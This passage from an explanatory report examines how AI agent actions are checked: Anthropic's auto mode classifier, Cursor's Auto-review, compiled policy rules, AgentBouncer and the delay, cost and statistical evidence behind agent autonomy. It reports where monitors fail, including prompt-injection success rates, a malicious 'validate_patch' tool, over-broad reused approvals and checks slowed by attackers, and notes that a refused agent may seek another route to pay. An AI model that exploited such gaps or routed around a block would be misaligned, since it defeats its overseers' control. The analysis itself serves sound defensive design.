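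Two outside companies also tested the system. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, though it missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Designers can evidently improve a check by changing what it takes into account.

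Trajectory Labs tested whether hostile instructions in web pages and other content could lead agents to do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the latest Claude models gave in to only 0.09% of attempts even with permission checks turned off, so the test left auto mode almost nothing to add. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about checking as such. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time when OpenAI's own automated reviewer checked its actions. (Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.)

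### Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, lets its classifier open and search the user's files before it decides. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, gives the example of a command that runs a script, which may be safe or unsafe depending on what the file contains. Anthropic's classifier relies on the user's messages and the tool calls, which protects it from hostile text in files but gives it less information about them.

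Auto-review checks only actions that neither an allowlist nor a protected environment already covers. It blocks about 4% of those and returns an explanation, which the agent can often use to find a narrower or safer action. The user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. According to Gomes and McPeak, some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

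Cursor reports how often Auto-review interrupts people but not how often it misses harmful actions, so these figures don't show how well it catches harm. A check that blocked 4% of actions at random would also interrupt few people. If one in a thousand reviewed actions were harmful, at least 39 of every 40 blocks would stop something harmless. The real proportion is probably higher than one in a thousand, since the easy cases never reach the classifier.

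Cursor tested for both kinds of error before release. It collected about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, removed duplicates and labelled 6,122 actions. It then added synthetic cases, such as agents reading secrets or changing live data, because the worst actions were too rare in normal use. Its developers also ran the same case through the classifier many times. They took mixed results, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four, as a sign that the written policy was unclear.

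### Compiling a written policy into rules

A company can also use a language model once, to turn its written policy into rules, and then check actions without one. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests this approach on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The model proposes rules built from a fixed list of conditions that people prepared, and ordinary code repairs or rejects the rules that can't work. While the agent is running, the remaining rules rely only on tool results and the user's messages, not on what the agent claims.

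The repair step matters because the proposed rules were often badly wrong. The shop's policy told the agent to authenticate the customer first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Code checks found structural defects like this one in 37% of the airline's candidate rules and 13% of the shop's. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of the airline's 14 rules and 3 of the shop's 5 couldn't function.

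Other errors appear only when a rule is applied. A telephone company's instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check. The researchers found the error by replaying old conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successfully completed tasks.

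With the finished rules in place, the share of changes to records that were violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. The researchers measured this with a separate, handwritten set of rules. The airline agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, because the finished rules blocked 226 requests. Even so, it completed 47.6% of its tasks with the rules and 39.2% without them. The shop agent completed 50.2% with the rules and 52.4% without them. Neither difference was statistically significant for single attempts.

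Yu and colleagues also built a model-based verifier that read the conversation before each change to the airline's records. Agents checked by the verifier completed 47.2% of tasks, almost the same as with the compiled rules. They succeeded in all five attempts on 38.0% of tasks, compared with 32.0% for the rules, a difference that was also not significant. However, 50 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either method. When a locally run model did the verifying, agents succeeded in all five attempts on only 16.0% of tasks, significantly below the rules. The rules also add almost no delay.

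This makes compiled rules a serious alternative where a company has a clear written policy, though the paper is a preprint by researchers at a company, Corners. Rigid rules can also stop a lot of harmless work. On a different benchmark, with no attack under way, the rules lowered the task completion rate by 5 percentage points for a travel agent and 8.3 for a banking agent, and by 76 in the worst case. One banking rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. It blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

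### Judging consent

That refused payment is partly a question of consent. A user who says "pay this bill" has presumably agreed to pay the account printed on it, but never named the account. Consent was also at issue in most of the auto mode misses Anthropic examined, where the classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might force-push, overwriting the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

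NOMOS avoids the question of what a customer's "yes" covers by requiring a separate confirmation for each change. This rule caused 61% of the blocks for the airline and 84% for the shop. But if one "yes" may cover all the changes an agent has just announced, the unprotected airline agent's violation rate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, so more than two-fifths of its violations depend on what the customer's "yes" meant.

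People also find it hard to judge whether a user has authorised a change. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people independently judged this for 106 changes an agent might make in an office task. They answered "unsure" in 75 of their 318 judgements and reached a clear majority on only 78 changes. The majority matched the benchmark's answer on 72 of those 78. So people are fairly reliable when the instructions are clear, but in many other cases only the user can settle the question.

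This also affects how to read tests of automated reviewers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested auto mode on 128 prompts and 253 actions. According to *SteerBench-Work* (2026), the prompts deliberately left the target, the extent of possible damage or the level of risk unclear. Holding back an action may be right in such cases, even if the benchmark counts the action as safe.

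Anthropic now expects users to be more explicit when they lift a block. Saying "you can force-push" is not enough, because the user must also name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user withdraws the instruction. But the classifier reads this instruction from the conversation each time, and the instruction can be lost if the program shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a fixed rule.

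### Writing the policy

Someone also has to decide what the check should enforce. Auto mode comes with a long list of default blocks, but the defaults don't identify which systems belong to the company. At first, the classifier treats almost everything outside the current project as external. Anthropic explains that companies use the settings to list the code repositories, storage and web domains they trust.

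Incomplete settings probably explain many of the cases where auto mode falls back on a person. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 actions to reach twenty false blocks by chance. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the company's systems. A person called in for this reason should correct the settings as well as answer the prompt, or the same blocks will recur.

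Compiled rules can also miss parts of a policy without producing an error. NOMOS drew rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 in the shop's. Two clauses in the shop's policy, on where refunds may go and on exchanging an item for the same item, had no compiled rule and accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining violations. The researchers found these violations because they had handwritten rules for both clauses, which they added only after an audit. Violations of a clause that neither set of rules covered would have gone undetected.

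Policies also change. When Cursor revised the categories its classifier should recognise, it had to relabel or rebuild its test cases because the old labels reflected the old policy. If the shop changes its returns policy, it needs to update its test cases in the same way before trusting its check again.

### When the agent and the checker make the same mistake

A model-based check helps most when its mistakes differ from the agent's, which is hard to ensure if both use similar models. By default, auto mode's classifier is a Claude model checking a Claude agent, and if that model is unavailable, the session's own model may check instead. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models used as evaluators can favour outputs like their own.

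Suppose a customer writes that her lamp arrived on 10/11. If the agent reads this as 11 October when she meant 10 November, it may refuse a return that is still within the deadline. A checker trained on similar text may read the date the same way and approve the refusal. A rule that takes the delivery date from the courier's record would avoid this mistake.

The published figures don't show how large the problem is. Auto mode missed 17% of harmful actions from real sessions but only 5.7% of the synthetic data leaks, as one would expect if the classifier shared some of the agent's misjudgements. But the difference could just as well arise because consent was more doubtful in the real cases.

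Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily catch what an automated check misses, since the testers in Anthropic's study stopped few of the dangerous commands that its classifier allowed. Combining checks that work in different ways is a better safeguard. A shop that uses a model to review refunds can also keep a $200 limit in its payment tool, which applies however the model interprets the customer's message. Anthropic has moved in this direction by designing its classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

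## How much delay does checking every action add?

When an agent must wait for a check before acting, the check can take a fifth of a millisecond with a written rule, a second or more with a language model, and several minutes with a person. The total delay over a task therefore depends mainly on how many actions go to the slower kinds of check.

### Measured delays

Written rules take almost no time. Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, timed a program that compares each tool call with a written policy and then allows it, denies it or asks the user. In 14 tests on a Mac, which included attempts to read a private key and delete a database table, the program decided in 0.198 milliseconds on average. Running the tool itself typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. (Aravind also wrote the program, and the figure covers only the decision to ask a user, not the time the user takes to answer.)

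Checking with a model takes longer because the model has to read the context and write an answer. Chen and colleagues timed Safety Sentry, their model for deciding when an agent should ask the user. It added 1.57 seconds to a step that took the agent 3.75 seconds. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, took only 0.15 seconds on the same graphics card, but it just answers "safe" or "unsafe". Safety Sentry also gives a reason and, where needed, a question for the user. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained another small model to judge tool calls before they run. It took 0.6 seconds per call and 2.5 seconds per task, or about 7% of the total task time.

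Two other studies measured longer tasks. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) put a check between a coding agent and the operating system, which lengthened the average software repair from 60 to 108 seconds. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared checks for household robots in a simulator. The slowest, RoboSafe, has a language model reason about every low-level action and took 22.8 seconds per attempt to carry out an instruction.

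| Check | Time added | Test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWall (rules) | 0.198 ms per tool call | 14 tool calls on macOS | Aravind |
| Llama Guard 3 (bare verdict) | 0.15 s per step | 277 agent steps, one NVIDIA A40 card | Chen and colleagues |
| Safety Sentry (verdict and reason) | 1.57 s per step | The same steps and card | Chen and colleagues |
| StepGuard (verdict and reason) | 0.60 s per call, 2.53 s per task | AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents; every call checked | Zheng and colleagues |
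| AgentBouncer (rules, then a model) | From 60 s to 108 s per task | 85 software repairs, GPT-5.6 Luna as agent and checker | Joos and Pradel |
| AgentSpec (rules) | 0.00 s per episode | Household tasks in a simulator | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard (one model call per check) | 0.12–0.60 s per episode | The same simulator | Wang and colleagues |
| RoboGuard (rules that a model adapts to the scene) | 7.59 s per episode | The same simulator | Wang and colleagues |
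| MADRA (several models debate) | 9.72 s per episode | The same simulator | Wang and colleagues |
| RoboSafe (a model reasons about every action) | 22.81 s per episode | The same simulator | Wang and colleagues |

These rows are not strictly comparable because a tool call, a task and a robot's episode are different amounts of work, and the equipment differs. Safety Sentry and StepGuard are both models of about four billion parameters from the Qwen family. Safety Sentry wrote an average of 78 tokens (word fragments) per check in 1.57 seconds, while StepGuard wrote 196 in 0.6 seconds. StepGuard produced text more than six times as fast, and most of that difference probably comes from the hardware and the software running the models, not from the design of the checks.

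Averages can also hide a delay. With one version of EMBGuard, the robot's episodes took 0.96 times as long as with no check. The check added time, but it also ended some episodes early by blocking them, even though every instruction in this comparison was harmless. The table therefore gives the time each robot check took on its own. A company measuring its own system can avoid this problem by timing completed tasks separately from blocked ones.

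### Adding up the delay over a task

Suppose every action first goes through a rule check, which sends some actions on to a model and some to a person. Let n be the number of actions, q the share that goes to the model and r the share that goes to the person. If the agent waits each time, the total delay is:

n(t_rule + q t_model + r t_human)

Each t is the average time that kind of check takes. For a person, this includes the time before she notices the request.

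In a hypothetical case with 200 actions, checking each action against the rules takes 0.2 milliseconds. The rules send 3% of the actions to a model, which takes 1.2 seconds per action, and 0.5% to a person, who takes five minutes per action.

| Reviewer | Actions reviewed | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 200 | 0.04 s |
| Model | 6 | 7 s |
| Person | 1 | 300 s |

The person accounts for almost 98% of the delay, although she answers only one question. Making the model twice as fast would save less than four seconds. If the model reviewed all 200 actions, its delay would rise from 7 to 240 seconds, which is still less than the wait for the person's answer. So the task would finish sooner if having the model review everything made that question unnecessary. Whether the company should trust the model with that question depends on the error rates in the previous section.

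The formula leaves out the time an agent loses when it has to try again after a false block. Once that time is counted, a slower check can take less time overall than a fast one. At the false-block rates Anthropic reported for auto mode, 200 harmless actions would lead to 17 false blocks with the fast verdict alone and about one with the reasoning step added. If the agent needs another 3.75-second step after each false block, the fast verdict alone adds about 64 seconds of retries. The reasoning step runs only on the 17 flagged actions, so it saves time overall if it takes less than about 3.5 seconds for each.

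### Can every step wait for a check?

The invented case shows why no company can hold up every step for human approval. If a person took five minutes over each of the 200 actions, the task would take more than 16 hours longer. Even a person who sat at the screen and answered each request in 16 seconds, the median for the shortest prompt in the display experiment described earlier, would add 53 minutes. An agent that needs 3.75 seconds a step would finish all its own work in under 13 minutes.

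When a model does the checking, whether the delay is acceptable depends on the model and the job. At 1.2 seconds a check, the 200 actions would take about a third longer. A customer in a live chat may notice that, but nobody will mind it in a job that runs overnight. StepGuard's checks on every tool call took up 7% of the task time, which most companies could probably accept, but RoboSafe made the robot's episodes more than four times as long.

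Checking all 200 actions against simple rules takes a fraction of a second, so a company can check every action this way before it runs and use slower reviewers selectively. Rules are limited more by which policies someone can write as rules than by how long they take to run.

### Sorting 28,000 requests

The answer also depends on what counts as a step. AgentBouncer checks system calls rather than tool calls. System calls are the requests that running programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program, and one tool call can produce thousands of them. Checking at this level can reveal actions that aren't visible in the tool call. In one of Joos and Pradel's tests, a tool called "validate_patch" validated the agent's code change but also tried to delete a system file.

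An average software repair led to about 28,000 decisions. A language model that took 3.3 seconds for each would have needed 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per repair. AgentBouncer instead handles most requests with a list of 60 kinds of access that any task may need, such as reading shared program libraries:

| How AgentBouncer decided | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of allowed access | 96.69% |
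| Memory of earlier decisions in the same task | 3.28% |
| Language model | 0.03%, or 7.8 per task |

The model's work falls from 25.5 hours to 25 seconds per repair, and its cost to about a third of a cent.

These 25 seconds are only about half of the added time. Most of the rest probably comes from intercepting 28,000 requests, since even one millisecond for each adds 28 seconds. The rule term in the formula is negligible for 200 tool calls but not when n is this large.

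Only 0.03% of decisions need the model's judgement, but the task depends on some of them. Joos and Pradel tried denying everything that wasn't on the fixed list instead of using the model. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8% of its repairs, down from 73%, because it could no longer write to the files it was supposed to fix.

When a fast check sorts actions, nobody looks again at the ones it wrongly allows. But the sorting can be finer than a fixed list. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) compares each action with the agent's earlier legitimate runs. It records where every value in a tool call came from, such as the user's request or an email the agent has read. A fast classifier then allows the action, blocks it or marks it as unclear. A list of known values from trusted sources clears some of the unclear actions, and a language model judges only the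 rest.

If the shop's agent emails a supplier at an address from the shop's contacts, and has done so before, this design probably wouldn't need the model. An email to a new address taken from an incoming message would be more likely to need it. But the shop first needs a record of good runs to learn from. The agent also has to state the source of each value in every call, and writing this extra text probably adds a little time that a measurement of the check alone would miss.

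### Reusing decisions

AgentBouncer saves each of the model's decisions until the task ends, so if the agent edits the same file ten times, the model reviews only the first edit. The model can also extend an approval to everything in a folder, so a test run that writes dozens of temporary files needs only one decision.

Reusing an approval is risky when it covers too much. In one test, the model let a harmless command read a file about the computer's processor, and extended that approval to the large system folder containing the file. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting in the same folder without another check. Reused approvals let through 2 of the 340 attacks in the tests. These 2 are not counted among the fast list's mistakes.

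An approval can also go out of date. If an attacker changes a script after the model has approved running it, the changed version will run, although AgentBouncer still checks the files the script opens and the connections it makes. Joos and Pradel delete the remembered decisions after every task because another task may justify different access. Keeping them longer would save more time but would also apply old approvals to situations the model never evaluated.

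The shop could reuse decisions similarly. Once a model has approved an email to a supplier, the approval might cover further emails to that address during the same task. Approval of one refund shouldn't cover a second, since the check is meant to catch errors like paying twice.

### Smaller models and shorter answers

A check also takes less time if it writes less. In Chen and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3 produced three tokens per step and was ten times as fast as Safety Sentry, which saves 284 seconds over 200 steps. But when Llama Guard 3 flags an action, the employee has to work out the reason from the full record. If she gets one such request in the 200 steps and needs five minutes longer to understand it, she loses more time than the faster check saved.

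Safety Sentry outputs its reasoning first, then its decision, then an explanation for the user. A program could let an approved action proceed as soon as the decision appears, and wait for the explanation only when the decision is to ask or refuse. This would reduce the delay without reducing accuracy, though the program would still have to wait for the reasoning.

A faster model may also be worse at checking actions. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 did better than StepGuard on openly harmful requests but far worse on actions in a benchmark that centres on instructions hidden in outside content. Joos and Pradel suggest training a small model for the checker's task, which seems more promising than choosing a general one for its speed. Someone then has to collect the training examples and update them when the policy changes.

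### Checking earlier, or at the same time

The later a check runs, the more work is wasted when it blocks a task. Wang and colleagues measured how long a robot's episode ran before a check stopped it, compared with the same task without a check. When Llama Guard 3 Vision checked only the text of the instruction, it stopped the episode after 2% to 6% of the normal time. When it checked the finished plan, it stopped the episode after 30% to 88%, because the robot had to write the plan first. RoboGuard could take up to 3.8 times the normal time, because it sends a rejected plan back for another attempt. But an early check has less information, so it can't catch a dangerous step that the agent hasn't planned yet.

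Several checks on the same action can run at the same time. If a fraud check takes two seconds and a privacy check takes one, running them together delays the action by two seconds instead of three. But the shop then pays for both checks even when one alone would have blocked the action.

The check can also run while the agent carries on, as both OpenAI's and Anthropic's kits allow. Suppose each step takes the agent 3.75 seconds and the check takes 1.57 seconds. If the check starts when the action does, it finishes before the agent has chosen its next action, so the agent loses no time. The check can't prevent the first bad action this way, but it can stop everything after it.

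This only works if checks finish as fast as the agent acts. If a check takes five seconds and handles one action at a time, it completes 150 checks while the agent takes 200 actions. At the end of the task, 50 actions are still unchecked, and a harmful one among them may already have led to others. The program then has to run several checks at once or pause the agent until the checks catch up.

### Acting first and undoing later

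A late check is most useful when the shop can reverse any mistake the check finds. If the shop holds each refund for an hour before sending it to the bank, as in the first section, even a slow check has plenty of time to finish while the agent moves on to the next email. The customer waits an hour longer for her $80.

Other actions take effect too quickly for this. AgentSentinel, one of the systems that Joos and Pradel compared with theirs, monitors programs and stops them after the model classifies an event as unsafe. In 24 of the 340 attacks, it stopped the program only after all the damage was done, and in another 37, only after part of it was done. For example, it detected the deletion by "validate_patch", but the file was already gone.

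Late checks can also judge an action using outdated information. Of AgentSentinel's 36 false alarms in runs without attacks, 29 occurred mostly because the system compared an event with old information about a tool call. Giving up the ability to block actions doesn't necessarily reduce delay either. AgentSentinel made about 64 model calls per task and lengthened tasks by 356%, compared with 79% for AgentBouncer.

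Monitoring without any power to stop or undo actions adds the least delay, because nothing waits for it. It is also the only option for some policies. If the shop requires a confirmation email after every refund, no check before the refund can establish that the email will follow. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a logic solver to compare an agent's actions with written policies. The system can block an action when a policy requires something to have happened first, but it waits until the end of the run to judge whether anything required afterwards has happened.

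### Slow outliers

The average delay is a poor guide to the longest waits. Suppose a model usually checks an action in 1.2 seconds, but one check in a hundred takes 20 seconds because the service is busy. If the model checks all 200 actions in a task, the chance of at least one 20-second wait is 87%, compared with about 6% if it checks only six. Sorting actions by risk therefore makes the delay more predictable as well as shorter.

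Engineers often report the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of checks finish. Aravind gives 0.745 milliseconds for AgentWall, but with 14 tests this is the slowest result, so it can't rule out a rare delay of a second. A company that wants to know about one-in-a-thousand delays needs to time many thousands of checks, preferably at its busiest hour.

People's response times vary even more. If an employee answers nine requests in one minute each and the tenth after an hour, the average is about seven minutes, though none of the ten took close to that long. The average works for estimating the total delay over many tasks, but the shop should tell a customer how long she may have to wait in a bad case.

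Slow checks can also make commands fail. In Joos and Pradel's tests, each tool call had to finish within four minutes, including time spent on checks. At 3.3 seconds each, about 73 model decisions within a single command would use up the four minutes, and the command would fail even if the model had approved everything.

### When a check doesn't answer in time

Every synchronous check needs a time limit, and the company has to decide whether an action goes ahead (failing open) or is blocked (failing closed) when the limit passes. OpenAI's advice to fail closed in sensitive security work makes sense, but a company that did the same for every order lookup would stop all its agents whenever the checking service was briefly slow or unavailable.

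The formula for when to ask can also help when a check stops working. The $500 refund from earlier has a 2% chance of being bad, and the check catches 80% of bad refunds, so paying it without the check adds about $8 in losses on average. If holding the refund until the check works again costs the shop $1 in goodwill, the shop should hold it. An order lookup can go ahead because checking it would prevent almost no loss.

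The chance of harm may also be higher than usual when a check times out. If the shop pays whenever the checking model is slow, a dishonest customer can try to slow it down, perhaps by sending an enormous message. Failing open, or letting the action proceed, therefore suits actions with small, reversible effects, whatever the average risk. Failing closed, or blocking the action, is safe only where doing nothing does little harm, which isn't true of every machine or emergency.

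If the model checking an action doesn't answer, the program can often do better by falling back on a stricter rule, such as paying refunds up to $50 and sending the rest to an employee. The program should also tell the agent that the check wasn't completed, because an agent that receives an ordinary refusal may look for another way to make the payment.

When the checking service is down, each action is delayed until its check times out. With a ten-second limit, an agent that tried 200 actions would spend 33 minutes waiting. After a few time-outs in a row, the program should stop trying and tell somebody.

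### The running cost of human review

The delay a person adds can be longer than the time she is paid for. If she takes five minutes to answer but spends only 33 seconds reading, the customer waits five minutes and the shop pays for 33 seconds. In the display experiment, 33 seconds was the median time for a decision with the fullest prompt. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, one such decision costs about 28 cents.

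One human decision costs much more than running a cheap agent. AgentBouncer added $0.0036 in model fees per repair, an increase of 38%, so the agent and its check together cost about 1.3 cents. If every repair also needed one human decision, human review would account for about 95% of the running cost. If only one repair in ten needed a decision, it would still account for about two-thirds. With an agent that costs $2 a task, one decision per task would be only about 12% of the total. Human review makes up most of the cost when the agent is cheap or the questions are frequent, and replacing the model-based check with a cheaper one then saves almost nothing.

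The shop can buy shorter waits by keeping its reviewer less busy. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and reading times vary widely, the average wait before the reviewer starts is the reading time multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of her time she is busy. With a reading time of 33 seconds:

| Share of time busy | Average wait before she starts | Cost per decision, including idle time |
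|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 seconds | 55 cents |
| 90% | About 5 minutes | 31 cents |

Giving more requests to a reviewer who is idle for half the day would, by this calculation, save 24 cents a decision but make each customer wait more than four minutes longer. The shop could also give her other work for the quiet periods. That would recover the cost of the idle time, but every request would then interrupt whatever she was doing.

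## How much autonomy do agents get today, and what evidence would justify more?

Users of Claude Code give it more autonomy as they gain experience, and by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Anthropic argues that its models could handle even more autonomy. The evidence for that is weaker than it first looks, partly because a company needs a very long record of work without failures to rule out even moderately rare ones.

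### A million tool calls

The most detailed data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. They also randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. They had to judge each of these calls separately because Anthropic can't reliably link them into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data themselves, so a Claude model did the classifying.

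Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn ends when the agent finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts it.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

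That is plausible, but the two percentages don't establish it. An agent that never stops for approval may do more in each turn, so interruptions per turn could rise even if nobody watches more closely. The sample also includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had to start about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the beginning. Most interruptions probably had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

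The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

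In the API sample, 80% of calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on very simple ones, such as editing a line of code (87%).

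Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions. At that rate, a task with 200 calls would include one or two. The share would vary a lot between jobs. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file. The shop's agent, however, emails a customer in almost every task, which is Anthropic's example of an irreversible action.

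These findings cover only Anthropic's models, and the company couldn't tell real actions from tests. It suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls, such as apparent data thefts, were security evaluations.

### Switching off the prompts

The June 2026 figure isn't directly comparable with the February percentages, which track users by experience. It also leaves out people who get much the same result by writing rules that let shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule. It counted 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules cover programs such as Python, which can run practically anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

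Since then, Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. As a result, a session without human approvals may now have other checks.

### Could agents handle more than they get?

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between what its models could do alone and what people let them do. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* makes the related claim that most people use only a small part of what current models can do. Both companies sell these models and gain if customers use them more.

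Anthropic reports that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could already have worked for longer. The longest turns later became somewhat shorter, and the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

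Anthropic also compares its longest turns, about 42 minutes, with an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a human expert nearly five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so speed may explain the whole gap between the two figures. Anthropic warns that they aren't directly comparable.

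The estimate is also for a success rate of 50%, which few companies would accept from an agent working alone. METR gives its agents more than a hundred software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, reported METR's 2025 figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

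METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If GPT-5's two figures lie on a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, its 99% horizon is about half a minute. This estimate is too rough to rely on, but it illustrates how quickly task length shrinks as the required reliability rises.

Newer models have much longer horizons, and METR has had trouble measuring them. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same model's horizon at an 80% success rate was about 4 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) then updated METR's chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI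 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that week is a 50% horizon, and the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours.

Performance at real work appears to be much lower. Naam, a critic of these charts, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own agents. On real work inside the companies, agents succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure he had raised to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Part of the gap comes from how people estimate task length, since an expert who knows a project needs far less time than the newcomers METR uses for comparison. Still, METR's own researchers found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In the November update, METR asked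 models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

One detail in METR's data supports wider autonomy for some work. On tasks of about the length at which GPT-5 succeeds half the time, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could let the agent do the first group alone despite its poor average, but it would need its own records to identify those tasks.

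### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose an agent fails on each action with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n actions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 100 clean actions, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.) Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean actions. If one action fails, it takes about 4,700 actions in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

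The shop can combine this with the rule for when to ask. With the earlier invented figures (reviews that cost $2 and catch 80% of bad refunds), the agent should pay by itself if the share of bad refunds is below a threshold that depends on their size:

| Size of refund | Pay without asking if the bad share is below | Clean refunds needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 3.7% | About 80 |
| $500 | 0.6% | About 500 |
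| $8,000 | 0.04% | About 8,000 |

The shop needs more evidence to justify autonomy for larger refunds, but it has less. At one $8,000 refund a week, collecting enough would take about 150 years. A track record can't justify autonomy for actions like this, so the shop has to keep requiring human approval or find another way to limit the loss.

Requiring a perfect record can also exclude good agents. If 2% of the shop's refunds are bad, the agent should be paying $80 refunds alone, but it would have only about a one-in-five chance of paying 80 of them without a bad one. A longer record that allows a few failures is a fairer test.

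The formula assumes that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers catch only a share h of them, the bound becomes 3 / (hn). At the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, 3,000 apparently clean actions would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 136, and the shop would need about 22,000 to lower that bound to 1 in 1,000. An employee who approves refunds without reading them therefore gives the shop almost no protection and very little evidence about whether the agent should have more autonomy.

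### Small failure rates over long tasks

Even a low failure rate adds up over a long task. If an agent is 99.9% reliable on each action, the probability that 500 independent actions all succeed is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Raising that to 95% requires about 99.99% reliability per action, and demonstrating that reliability takes around 30,000 actions without a failure.

An automated check can also reduce how many harmful actions get through. In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode caught 83% of real harmful actions. If a check stops that share, a rate of 1 harmful action in 1,000 falls to about 1 in 5,900, and the chance that nothing harmful gets through in 500 actions is 92%.

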